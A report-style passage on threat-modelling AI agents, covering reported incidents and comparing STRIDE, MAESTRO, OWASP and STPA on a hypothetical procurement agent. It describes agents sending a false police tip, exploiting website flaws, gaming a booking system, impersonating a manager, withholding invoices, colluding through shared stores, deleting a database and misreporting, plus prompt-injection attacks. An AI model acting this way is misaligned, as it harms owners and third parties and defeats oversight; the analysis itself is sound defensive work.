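In October Anthropic reported that Claude Haiku 4.5, during a task that did not involve hacking, had sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic had given the model live internet access and asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it came to a page about the homicide and sent the tip. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

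The model submitted the false tip to police through a public form, so it needed no special access and bypassed no technical barrier. It broke the ordinary rule against giving the police false information, which nobody had written into its instructions. The tip was flagged as spam and never reached investigators. Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The case looks more like an error than overreach, and an access review would not have prevented it.

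Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) also describes more serious actions, in which models used basic software flaws to run commands or bypassed restrictions on data, in some cases on federal, state and local government sites. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House, which directed AI companies to secure their systems. Anthropic also turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

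In Australia, an OpenAI agent entered a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent* reports that it reached both public and non-public files. Hopewell (2026), in *OpenAI caught in Medicare 'hack', Australian PM reveals*, dates the access to June. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed it in late September. He said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed, as SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports, but warned that other government systems might also have been affected. How far the case applies to ordinary deployment depends on whether OpenAI was testing the agent or a customer was using it.

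### A case from ordinary use

The gym-booking case is smaller, but it comes from everyday use. An AI assistant booking classes for a gym customer changed the booking system to reserve places further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the agent could not undo it. ABC News reported the case on 10 August, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the parent body of the Australian Cyber Security Centre, responded with a notice the next day (ASD, 2026). The notice does not give the date of the booking or identify who discovered the changes.

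This agent was overreaching too. ASD calls this behaviour specification gaming, one of the risks in the May guidance. Another customer lost out, despite having no say in the agent's setup. ASD recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly when they may affect other people or outside services. It also tells organisations that run online services to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses quickly and at scale. The gym therefore has to prepare for other people's agents even if it never deploys its own.

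The most serious harm in these cases came from a test with safeguards off. In the one clear case from ordinary use, someone lost a place on a waiting list. This is only weak evidence that normal safeguards work, because AI companies keep detailed records of their tests, while an ordinary business may never notice a small change made under a valid login. Even Anthropic, which was running the test, took about two months to detect and report the police tip.

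### How much is new

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the Hugging Face intrusion used familiar methods, that only its speed and autonomy were new, and that its lasting lessons are old ones. SANS, a security training organisation, advises companies to isolate any system that runs code, give software accounts little access and short-lived credentials, and watch those accounts for unusual behaviour. Soon after the July disclosures, SANS also advised treating OpenAI's account of the incident as marketing until someone corroborated it. The August investigation confirmed the attack but disputed the view, which SANS had repeated, that the agents were after the answer key.

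The evidence supports SANS's position on prevention, because the agents relied on a shared login, credentials people had left exposed online, and a service that linked supposedly isolated sandboxes. OpenAI agrees that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication remain essential, but it wants several independent controls for each purpose because agents may defeat any single control.

Some of the problems are newer. SANS itself points out that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the material, so it had to switch to a model it could run on its own machines. The decision of 27 June is also hard to explain as a failure to apply old lessons, because the monitoring tool worked and the responders correctly identified the source of the activity. They still had to decide whether the company's own test agents counted as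 intruders, and the usual rules about access and isolation do not settle that.

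## Applying STRIDE to an AI agent

The question that OpenAI's responders faced in June should come up earlier, during threat modelling, while a system is still being designed. STRIDE, one of the most widely used threat-modelling checklists, is much older than AI agents.

### Six threats and four kinds of element

Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, proposed the six categories to Microsoft's product teams as a way to find threats during design. The paper appeared in an internal journal, and Shostack, in *20 Years of STRIDE*, notes that it did not become public for over a decade. Adam Shostack later ran threat modelling at Microsoft. Each category is the failure of a property that a secure system should have, and Shostack (2007), in *STRIDE chart*, gives the pairs with short definitions. In the manufacturer's case they look like this:

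| Category | Property it violates | Meaning | Example at the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Pretending to be someone or something else | An outsider emails the company as a supplier |
| Tampering | Integrity | Modifying data or code | Someone alters a supplier's bank details |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Claiming not to have done something | A clerk denies having approved a payment |
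| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to someone not authorised to see it | One supplier learns another's prices |
| Denial of service | Availability | Denying or degrading service to users | The payment system crashes on the day invoices fall due |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Gaining capabilities without proper authorisation | A clerk obtains the finance manager's approval rights |

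Microsoft's teams at first asked about every category at every part of a diagram. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?* recounts how they noticed that some threats make sense only for some kinds of element. This is the resulting table:

| Element | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
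|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Process | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data store | No | Yes | Logs only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data flow | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

A data store does not run code, so elevation of privilege does not apply to it. Repudiation matters for logs because an attacker who floods or deletes a log can then deny what it recorded. When an external entity is a person, someone else can impersonate them (spoofing) and they can deny having done something (repudiation), but the other four threats do not make much sense for a person outside the system.

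Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, traces the table to an unpublished analysis of reported security flaws, makes "no claim of universal applicability" for it, and expects other organisations to extend it. Shostack suggests adding information disclosure *by* an external entity, which would cover some privacy problems. The standard table doesn't cover this because it lists only threats *to* an element, a limitation that matters a good deal for AI agents.

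### The agent as something others attack

In the manufacturer's diagram, suppliers and the finance manager are external entities, the mail server and the payment system are processes, and the contract archive and the payment log are data stores. The company runs the agent itself, so the team draws it as another process on the trusted side of the boundary, between the mail server and the payment system.

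All six categories then apply to the agent, and for each one the team asks what an attacker could do to it. This works well for the hijacked agent. An email with a prompt injection alters the text the model works from, which is tampering. It also lets an outsider use the agent's right to make payments, which is elevation of privilege. The team could find the $9,500 theft under either heading. It would probably miss the agent that used the finance manager's login, because nobody attacked that agent.

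### The agent as an outsider

An example from Hernan and colleagues suggests drawing the diagram differently. A company collects sales figures from its salespeople's laptops. The first diagram shows the programs on the laptops in detail. The improved one replaces them with external entities, because an attacker at that end can send anything without using the company's software. Whoever analyses the server can then no longer assume that the laptops behave as designed.

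*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues for treating the model behind an agent the way an operating system treats an ordinary program, checking its requests without assuming that it is well behaved. The company would then block a forbidden payment whether the cause was an injected email, a mistake or a misaligned model.

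Once the manufacturer moves the agent outside the trust boundary, the element table lists only spoofing and repudiation as threats to the agent itself. The harm the agent could do appears as threats to the systems it calls.

| Category | Agent as process: threats to the agent | Agent as external entity: threats to the agent | Agent as external entity: threats to the systems it calls |
|---|---|---|---|
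| Spoofing | Another program uses the agent's login | Another program uses the agent's login | The agent approves a payment as the finance manager |
| Tampering | A supplier's email plants instructions, or someone edits the agent's memory | None | The agent changes a supplier's bank details |
| Repudiation | A clerk has the agent make a payment, then denies asking for it | The agent reports that an invoice never arrived when it did | The agent deletes log entries, so nobody can trace a payment |
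| Information disclosure | An outsider gets contract prices out of the agent | None | The agent copies prices from the archive into an email to a supplier |
| Denial of service | A flood of long emails stops the agent from paying invoices | None | The agent sends so many requests that the payment system stops responding |
| Elevation of privilege | An outsider gains the use of the agent's right to pay | None | The agent gains the right to approve payments above $10,000 |

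This drawing does show the threat behind the $14,000 payment. The agent spoofed the finance manager and so gained a privilege it lacked. A team that had written down this threat might have required the manager to confirm large payments on a device the agent could not access.

Repudiation applies to AI agents because an agent can give a false account of its actions without meaning to deceive anyone. According to a handout from Rose-Hulman, an engineering college, based on a later book by Shostack, repudiation can be "honest or false" and designers should ask what evidence they have. With agents the evidence is often poor because, as *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, the agent whose action is in question may also be the one that has to report it. If the agent reports that an invoice never arrived, the manufacturer needs the mail server's own record to check the claim.

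The manufacturer needs both drawings, because if the team drew the agent only as outside the system, it would no longer look for someone editing the agent's memory, and if it drew the agent only as inside, it would overlook what the agent might do to the payment system. Hernan and colleagues likewise say that a complete model of their sales system would cover both sides, showing each as external to the other.

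Drawing the AI components a second time adds to a job that is already large. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies a small company's system with 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. Under the element table, that makes 60 + 21 + 81 + 4 = 166 combinations of element and threat before the second drawing. A team with limited time could reserve the second drawing for agents that can spend money, change records or access other people's credentials.

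### Whether an agent fits in the diagram at all

*Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), by the security testing company Bishop Fox, argues that STRIDE "breaks down" for AI agents because an agent is a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. An agent may also be a trusted insider to one system and a hostile outsider to another.

Drawing the agent in more detail resolves much of this. The agent's memory and standing instructions are data stores, the software that runs its loop is a process, and its exchanges with tools are data flows. The model can be an external entity to all of them. The element table then applies to each part separately. If the agent is an insider to one system and an outsider to another, the team can make two drawings.

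Bishop Fox takes a milder view elsewhere in the same article, saying that AI "doesn’t break STRIDE" but does break the idea that systems have fixed roles. Its example is an agent that books flights. If the agent only looks things up in an internal database, Bishop Fox finds that the threats are materially the same as for conventional software. If the agent can also write to the database of travel approvals, Bishop Fox classes the risk that it will alter those approvals as tampering. Bishop Fox recommends combining STRIDE with a method written for AI agents, mainly to examine the agent's components more closely.

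The arrows in even a detailed data-flow diagram show where information goes, but not whether it might act as an instruction, as a prompt injection does. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems, notes that security analysts have traditionally treated data flow separately from program control. The manufacturer can at least mark every arrow that brings an outsider's text to the model, then follow the arrows from the model to anything that moves money.

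The diagram also has to be complete before anyone uses it. Microsoft treats the threats to a given design as static because the same diagram always yields the same set. But an agent chooses its steps as it works, so nobody can list its execution flows beforehand, as *Agent-Sentry* (2026) observes. *Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) similarly argues that STRIDE models a system's architecture as static and handles emergent behaviour poorly.

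The manufacturer can partly solve this by drawing everything the agent could reach instead of the route it is supposed to take. The diagram would then include an arrow from the agent to the finance manager's login, which is missing from the intended route, and the team could remove that access before the agent used it. The team would need to update the diagram whenever someone gives the agent a new tool, and it will be wrong if the agent finds access that nobody knew about.

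### What STRIDE gains by ignoring motives

STRIDE avoids the earlier problem with NIST's intent scale because a threat need not be intentional. Kohnfelder and Garg define a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that can have an undesirable effect on a system. Their examples of repudiation include a user who accidentally deletes sensitive files and leaves no trace. The manufacturer can therefore record "the agent approves a payment as the finance manager" without deciding whether the agent was confused, overzealous or pursuing its own goal.

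This is an advantage because even human attackers' motives are hard to estimate. Shostack writes that makers of widely used software struggle to judge their attackers' resources, capabilities and motivations, since their customers face different enemies.

In practice, though, the method still leads designers to look for enemies. Kohnfelder and Garg reserve the word *attack* for a malicious intruder, and Hernan and colleagues tell designers to think like "all attackers" at once. A team following that advice may never consider an agent with no attacker behind it. Some researchers already define adversaries more broadly. *How Agents Ask for Permission* surveys ten works that defend against a "benign but fallible agent", more than for any other adversary. The manufacturer could do the same by adding the agent to the list of parties that might cause each threat.

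### Harm within the agent's authority

Changing the list of possible attackers does not help much when the agent does something it has permission to do, such as making the $6,000 payment for a quotation. Hernan and colleagues describe integrity as data and resources changing "only" in "appropriate ways by appropriate people". The agent was an appropriate payer, but the payment was inappropriate, so on this reading it counts as tampering. *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), a textbook chapter from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, defines tampering as *unauthorised* modification or deletion. The payment system had authorised the payment, so it is not tampering under this definition.

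The broader reading lets STRIDE cover almost any harmful payment, but it has little practical use. To apply it, the team must already know which payments are inappropriate, and the team can't learn this from the diagram. An arrow from the agent to the payment system means only that the agent may send payment requests.

The withheld invoices are harder to find. The agent sent nothing, so the payment system had no bad request to refuse, and every part of the diagram kept working. An analyst might call this denial of service to the new vendor, but would have to consider what the agent might fail to do, while the element table focuses attention on what might happen to each part.

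Kohnfelder and Garg knew about this kind of gap. They put three related dangers outside the six categories, as matters that software alone could not fully address:

- *Privilege misuse*, when someone with administrative access breaks security procedures.
- A *rogue administrator*, against whom they thought Microsoft's products could do very little.
- *Trust abuse*, when software from a trusted source violates the user's privacy requirements, intentionally or not.

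Trust abuse shows that STRIDE's inventors already saw trusted software as a possible source of harm. They asked product teams to consider these dangers anyway and to explain any they left unaddressed. A team that now uses only the six STRIDE categories misses this advice.

There is some evidence that newer methods have the same weakness. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three threat-modelling methods designed for AI systems, one of them based on STRIDE, to the small company's system, which reads customers' emails and produces market reports. They compared the results with ten major risks for language-model applications listed by the security organisation OWASP. All three methods identified risks of information disclosure and overload. Only the STRIDE-based method missed prompt injection. All three missed *excessive agency*, the risk of giving a model too much power to act without enough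 human oversight.

The result comes from one system, and the researchers matched the threats to OWASP's list themselves, leaving out doubtful matches. The system's AI components mainly processed emails and wrote reports, so excessive agency may have been less obvious than in an agent that makes payments. Still, the result fits the problem with the quotation, because a method that looks for ways to break a component may not reveal that the component has too much authority.

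In *Threat modeling agentic AI* (2026), security consultant Schneider recommends following a whole path through the system instead of checking one component at a time. In Schneider's example, an email assistant passes a STRIDE review at every component. The mailbox has access controls, the software filters retrieved documents, and each tool has a permission check. An attack can still succeed by using all of them as designed. A reviewer can see the problem by applying STRIDE to the path from the attacker's email to the final action.

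For the manufacturer, the path from a stranger's email to a $9,500 payment would stand out at once. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* gives a practical reason to look at whole sequences. Microsoft's red team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses, tested deployed agents for a year and found gradual escalation hard to detect because no single step was clearly abnormal. But looking at sequences helps less with the withheld invoices, because the withholding didn't start with an attacker's message.

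A more accurate diagram would not fix this, because it still would not show what the owner wants. The manufacturer has to write that down separately, for example as a rule that every payment must match a purchase order and a delivery record. A payment system that enforced the rule would have refused to pay for the quotation. A daily list of unpaid invoices, taken directly from the mail server, would have exposed the withheld ones. But even a perfectly enforced rule may not match what the owner wants, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats checking that a policy captures what people intended as an open research problem.

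### Channels that the diagram leaves out

Suppose the manufacturer adds a second agent to negotiate prices and draws no arrow between it and the procurement agent. Both can edit the notes in the supplier database, so either can leave text there for the other to read, which connects them even if nobody intended it. OpenAI's agents built their message board on a shared service in much the same way.

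The number of such links grows quickly with the number of agents. If *n* agents can all read and write the same store, each can send messages to the *n* − 1 others, which makes *n*(*n* − 1) one-way channels. Five agents have 20 channels, and fifty have 2,450.

A better diagram would fix much of this. The team can draw the supplier database as a data store, with one arrow for each agent that reads it and another for each that writes to it. Five agents need only ten arrows, and the diagram then shows that a note can pass from one agent to another. Hernan and colleagues list "Beware of shared resources" among their general design principles and tell analysts to identify a reader and a writer for every data store. In OpenAI's case, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* blames isolation that did not cover the shared service.

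Once the link is in the diagram, the team can use STRIDE to identify some of the threats. Microsoft describes a case in which a compromised agent claims a false identity or exaggerates its permissions to another agent, and the second agent assigns it work without checking. These are spoofing and elevation of privilege, and the team can find both if it draws a trust boundary between the agents.

But the element table lists only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service for a data flow. None of these directly covers two agents that exchange accurate messages, without interference, to do something their owner would reject. Information disclosure comes closest, if the owner has forbidden the agents to share what they know. The team therefore also has to ask whether each link between agents should exist. Even then, the diagram will not show a channel that an agent creates using access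 it gained after the team finished drawing.

### One model in several places

The manufacturer might also automate the checking, with one agent preparing payments, a second comparing them with the contracts, and a third watching the payment log for anything unusual. The diagram would show three processes, and the last two would appear to be independent checks on the first. But if all three run on the same model, they may miss the same problems.

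Suppose each of the two checking agents misses 5% of bad payments. If their errors are independent, about 25 in every 10,000 bad payments get past both. If they always make the same errors, 500 get past both and the second check adds nothing, although it looks just as useful in the diagram.

STRIDE would not normally reveal this, because the analyst examines each process separately. Hernan and colleagues admit that components that are individually immune to a threat may become susceptible when combined. They advise merging similar elements that use the same technology inside the same trust boundary, which could help here because the diagram would show three apparently independent agents as one. But it would also hide the differences between their instructions and permissions, which still matter.

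A better diagram would keep the three agents and show the model as a separate element connected to each. The team could then see that an outage at the model's supplier would stop the payments and both checks at once, and that a tampered model would affect all three. These are ordinary denial-of-service and tampering threats, so the better diagram fixes this part of the problem.

The diagram cannot show how often the agents would make the same mistake. The Hugging Face intrusion gives some reason for concern because most of the agents there ran the same model and behaved alike, although this may be partly because they had read the same messages. The manufacturer can test this more directly by giving both checking agents the same set of deliberately faulty payments and counting how many both miss.

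## Threat-modelling methods written for AI agents

Since early 2025, several groups have published threat-modelling methods for AI agents, usually because they think STRIDE covers agents poorly. A good test of these methods is the case of the procurement agent that withheld the rival vendor's invoices without any outsider steering it. To cover that case, a method must include agents that act against their owner when nobody has attacked them. Most of the new methods omit this threat, or name it without helping a team to find it.

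### New categories for attacks on agents

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE, A for "AI Agent-Specific Attacks". It covers prompt injection, context poisoning (planting false material in the text or memory an agent works from), unsafe tool invocation and reasoning subversion. A team that had to choose between tampering and elevation of privilege for the $9,500 hijacking can now clearly file it under this category. Unsafe tool invocation might also cover the payment for a quotation, although the category's name suggests an attacker. The agent that withheld invoices made no unsafe tool call, so the new category would not help a team identify that case.

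ASTRIDE is also software that reads a system diagram and lists the threats. Three models that accept images each produce a list, and a fourth model merges the lists. To train the image models, Bandara and colleagues used about 1,200 computer-generated diagrams with labelled threats, setting aside a sixth for testing. In their examples, one model found only a prompt injection before training, and afterwards also found context poisoning and unsafe tool invocation, as one would expect after training on such labels. Bandara and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the test diagrams and no comparison with human analysts. One model's error on diagrams outside its training set was up to three times its training error, which they recognise as a sign of overfitting.

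*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) keeps STRIDE's six categories but reinterprets them. (A method from 2021 has the same name.) Spoofing now means impersonating a trusted model, tampering means poisoning data or models, and repudiation means losing any record of where an output came from. Information disclosure means extracting training data through repeated queries, denial of service means exhausting computing resources, and elevation of privilege means getting a model to ignore its safety training. Of these new definitions, only the one for repudiation makes much sense without an attacker.

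The scoring in STRIDE-AI also assumes an attacker. It rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, and likelihood depends on how easy the attack is. An attack that needs large resources scores 1, and one a beginner could carry out with automated tools scores 5. Nobody attacked the agent that withheld the invoices, so the manufacturer would have no attack to rate.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried their method on a test chatbot that read customers' emails. They ran 50 hostile prompts three times each. The attacks succeeded 80% of the time at first and 15% after the researchers cleaned the incoming text and marked it off from the chatbot's instructions. This result supports those two fixes more than the method, because a team that had only read about prompt injection might have chosen the same ones. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one system and that different analysts might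 assign different scores.

MITRE, a US research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* defines an ATLAS tactic as an adversary's goal at some stage of an attack, and a technique as an action that serves that goal. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) counts 15 tactics and 66 techniques in September 2025, and Vectra AI counts 16 and 84 two months later. Some of the additions concern agents and came from work with the security company Zenity, which says its own catalogue documents attacks that people can use against AI agents.

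ATLAS is more explicit about evidence than the two STRIDE extensions. MITRE includes case studies and grades each technique by how well established it is, with the lowest grade for those that researchers have only shown to be feasible. This evidence concerns attacks and doesn't show whether teams that use the catalogue overlook fewer threats. MITRE's recent work also focuses on attackers outside the system. MITRE (2026) examined the open-source agent OpenClaw for the techniques that adversaries rely on, and the first attack simulations described in MITRE (2026) include prompt injection against company chatbots.

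A team could still treat its own agent as the adversary in ATLAS. That would help with agents like OpenAI's, which broke into Hugging Face much as a human intruder would, but not much with an agent that leaves invoices unpaid, because that doesn't resemble a break-in.

### Goals that someone else has corrupted

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, starts closer to the problem. Huang compares STRIDE with five other methods and lists "goal misalignment" among the things they often fail to cover. Huang's alternative, MAESTRO, divides an agent and its surroundings into seven layers. The manufacturer might fill them in like this:

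| Layer | At the manufacturer | One of Huang's threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model behind the agent | Someone copies the model through repeated queries |
| 2. Data operations | The contract archive and the agent's memory | Someone alters the data the agent uses |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The software that runs the agent's loop | A library contains malicious code |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The servers | An attacker moves from one server to others |
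| 5. Evaluation and observability | The payment log and the monitoring | Someone falsifies the monitoring data |
| 6. Security and compliance | The agent's login and the $10,000 limit | An attacker takes over an AI security tool |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Suppliers, staff and other agents | An outsider impersonates an agent |

Layer 6 cuts across all the others. The method has six steps. The team assigns each part of the system to a layer and records the agent's capabilities and goals. It reviews the threats to each layer, then looks for threats that cross layers. In Huang's example, an attacker gets in through the infrastructure and plants false data in the agent's data store, which corrupts the next version of the model. The team then rates each threat by likelihood and impact, plans defences, puts them in place and monitors for new threats.

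Writing down the agent's goals improves on a data-flow diagram, which leaves them out. But Huang's examples of misalignment involve tampering. One is a trading agent that maximises losses after someone corrupts it, and another is an agent whose goals change because of poisoned data. A few entries need no attacker, such as agents that inadvertently cause harm while competing for resources. Huang does not explain how a team would look for such cases, and reports no evaluation of the method.

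*MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, a longer version of the procedure, has ten phases. The one on threat actors lists outside attackers, malicious insiders, states, automated threats such as botnets, and "compromised agents". An agent in the company's own system therefore counts as an adversary only after someone has subverted it. A later checklist includes "model alignment" and "runaway agents". A careful analyst might connect these terms to the withheld invoices, but the checklist does not define them.

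Narajala and Narayan (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI* (not the paper of the same name by Zambare, Thanikella and Liu), list nine threats and pair them with six groups of defences called SHIELD:

| Threat | SHIELD defences |
|---|---|
| Hijacking of the agent's reasoning | Heuristic monitoring |
| Corruption or drift of its objectives | Heuristic monitoring |
| Poisoning of its knowledge or memory | Integrity verification |
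| Unauthorised actions | Segmentation, escalation control |
| Exhaustion of computing resources | Segmentation |
| False identities | Segmentation, integrity verification, escalation control |
| Abuse of people's trust in the agent | Decentralised oversight |
| Flooding of reviewers with trivial alerts | Decentralised oversight |
| Evasion of logging and detection | Heuristic monitoring, logging immutability |

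Segmentation limits which systems each part of the agent can reach. Heuristic monitoring raises an alert when the agent's behaviour departs from its usual pattern. Integrity verification detects changes to code, models or memory. Escalation control grants extra access only briefly and for a stated need. Logging immutability ensures that nobody can alter logs unnoticed. Decentralised oversight splits monitoring and approval among several independent people or systems.

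Objective drift is the threat closest to the withheld invoices, since an agent's priorities may shift gradually over many sessions without anyone noticing. But even here, Narajala and Narayan attribute the shift to manipulated feedback or other interference. The matching defence, heuristic monitoring, might also fail, because a few extra queries about invoices would look normal unless the monitoring compared vendors. Several other defences, such as logs that the agent can't change, work whatever the cause.

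A panel of seven security and AI specialists reviewed the threat list. Narajala and Narayan also studied past incidents and common agent software, but they did not test the threats or defences by attacking live agents, which they say still needs to be done. Their likelihood and impact ratings are judgements, and two of them use values that are not on their scales.

### OWASP's entries for misaligned agents

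OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) goes further. Most of the 17 threats it describes again begin with an attacker, but the seventh, "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors", includes agents that develop misaligned strategies "without direct malicious input". In one scenario, an agent manipulates its own availability targets to prevent its shutdown, which is close to what the procurement agent did. In another, an agent trades shares on inside information.

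The document is inconsistent about this. Its longer description of the same threat attributes the behaviour to attackers exploiting prompt injection or an AI's tendency to bypass constraints. The entry on rogue agents covers "malicious or compromised" ones, but does not explain how an agent could become malicious without being compromised. A team that read only these passages might go back to looking for an outside attacker.

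OWASP also offers a series of questions for finding the threats that apply. If an agent works out its own steps towards a goal, for example, the team should consider misaligned behaviour. The procurement agent does this, so the team would find the right threat without first imagining an attacker. The recommended defences include human confirmation of high-risk actions, logging, and checks for inconsistent behaviour. Confirmation would not catch the withheld invoices, because the agent never asked to pay them. OWASP leaves the choice of modelling method to the reader and points to MAESTRO's additions for agents.

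OWASP's shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, ends with an entry called "Rogue Agents". Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, associate it with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, gives three causes: repeated injections, compromised components and "behavioural drift", the only one that could occur without interference. The example is a coding agent at the software company Replit which, without being attacked, invented a maintenance task, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion. According to the security vendor PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, an agent is rogue under this entry because of how it behaves once it has diverged, regardless of how the divergence began. On that reading, the manufacturer could use the entry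 without knowing why its agent held back the invoices.

OWASP says more than 100 specialists contributed to the Top 10, and its lead writers tie the entries to real incidents. This is good evidence that the risks exist, but it does not show whether teams find more of them with the list than without it.

### Starting from losses instead of threats

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) comes from safety engineering, where accidents often happen without anyone intending harm. It also fits the six agencies' advice to look for failures in the interactions between components. *RL-STPA* (2026) traces the method to Nancy Leveson and summarises its view that accidents result from inadequate control of a system, which can happen even when no part has broken.

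The analysis has five steps:

1. List the losses the organisation will not accept, the *hazards* (states of the system that could lead to those losses) and the limits of the system under study.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to what, and what information comes back.
3. For each command, ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
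4. Work out why each unsafe command might occur.
5. Write requirements that prevent it.

Unlike in a data-flow diagram, an arrow from the agent to the payment system here means that the agent can make the payment system do something. A second arrow shows how the agent learns the result.

### One payment approval

The manufacturer might name two losses: paying money it does not owe, and losing a supplier by failing to pay what it does owe. The hazards are a payment made without a valid debt and a valid invoice left unpaid after its due date. In the control structure, the finance manager instructs the agent, the agent sends approvals to the payment system, and the payment system sends the money. The payment system reports each payment to the agent, which reports to the manager. The agent therefore controls the payment system and is controlled by the manager.

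The analyst then takes a single command, the approval of a payment, and asks how it could be unsafe.

| The approval is unsafe if the agent | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Gives it when it should not | It pays a quotation or a forged invoice, or uses the manager's login to pay $14,000 | The payment system refuses any payment without a matching order and delivery record, and the manager confirms large payments on a separate device |
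| Withholds it | It leaves the rival vendor's valid invoice unpaid | A clerk receives a daily list of unpaid invoices taken directly from the mail server |
| Gives it too early or too late | It pays before the goods arrive, or after the due date | The payment system waits for the delivery record, and the clerk's list shows due dates |
| Keeps it in force too long or ends it too soon | It lets a standing approval for a monthly fee outlast the contract | Standing approvals expire with the contract |

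The last row applies only to standing approvals, because a single approval is over in an instant. The other rows cover all four of the procurement agent's failures. The analyst finds the withheld invoices by asking a question that the method requires for every command, not by guessing what a disloyal agent might want. The order-matching rule and the list of unpaid invoices follow from the table, whereas with STRIDE the manufacturer had to think of them itself.

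Attackers enter the analysis at the fourth step, as one of several possible causes. The agent might leave a valid invoice unpaid because a mail filter delayed it, the agent misread the due date, a rival planted instructions in an email, or training left the agent with an aim of staying in use. The clerk's list would reveal the unpaid invoice in every case, so the manufacturer can write the requirement without first deciding whether its agent is a threat actor.

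The manufacturer may still need to know the cause later. An agent trying to stay in use could respond to the list by paying the rival on time and finding fault with the rival's deliveries instead. STPA identifies the safeguards the manufacturer needs but does not measure how hard an agent would work to get round them, so the manufacturer still has to test each safeguard as if against an adversary.

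### What researchers have tried so far

Published uses of STPA on AI agents are few and recent. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to an agent that resolves calendar clashes. In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to colleagues, even though there is no attacker and each tool works as intended.

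Doshi and colleagues first list the people the agent affects and what each of them values, such as privacy for the user and prompt notice for the user's coworkers. They then turn each value into a possible loss, derive requirements from the losses, and write the requirements as rules precise enough for software to enforce. One rule keeps private details out of emails to people who were not invited to the event. Another requires the agent to email every attendee immediately after it changes an event, which is unusual among security controls because it makes an action compulsory. The manufacturer could write a similar rule requiring every valid invoice to lead either to a payment or to a message to a clerk before the due date. Doshi and colleagues want software outside the agent to enforce such rules, so that the agent cannot bypass them.

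An automated search of a formal model, which describes the agent and its tools mathematically, quickly found sequences of steps that leaked private data when there were no rules. It found none when the rules applied, though it covered only sequences up to a fixed length. The software that would enforce the rules on a real agent had not yet been built. The rules also depend on labels that mark data as private or public, and a wrong label would undermine them.

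*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a coding agent inside an AI company. One unsafe command it identifies is stopping the agent only after it has done harm. This could happen without any equipment failing if staff see the problem but the approval procedure is slow, or if the warning reaches them late. OpenAI's June alert fits the same category, since the test run continued for another week after it. If an analyst had asked beforehand when it would be unsafe to withhold the stop command, OpenAI might have decided who had to give it.

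Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents about a generic company, and they have not confirmed that the hazards occur in practice. They also tried a related method for analysing how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident. This method needs no attacker, but it assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so they warn that it would not suit an agent that deliberately evades monitoring.

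### What the method costs

STPA takes a lot of work. For an agent with ten commands, the analyst has to answer 40 questions in the third step alone, then search separately for the causes of each unsafe command. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to suggest and group causes, but they caution that this can skew which causes people consider. A team that uses AI to save labour also has another system to analyse. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which calls STPA rigorous but labour-intensive, applies it to an AI tool that helps with such analyses. The hazards included a report sent out with unresolved errors.

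The result also depends on a correct control structure, which, like a data-flow diagram, will leave out any access that nobody knew about. The structure is harder to get right when it includes other companies' agents. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) reports Australian research which found that individually safe agents can still fail as a system, and that the risks can grow when the agents belong to different organisations. One example is a company's agent placing a purchase order with a supplier's agent. The company could include the supplier's agent in its control structure, but it would have to guess what instructions that agent follows.

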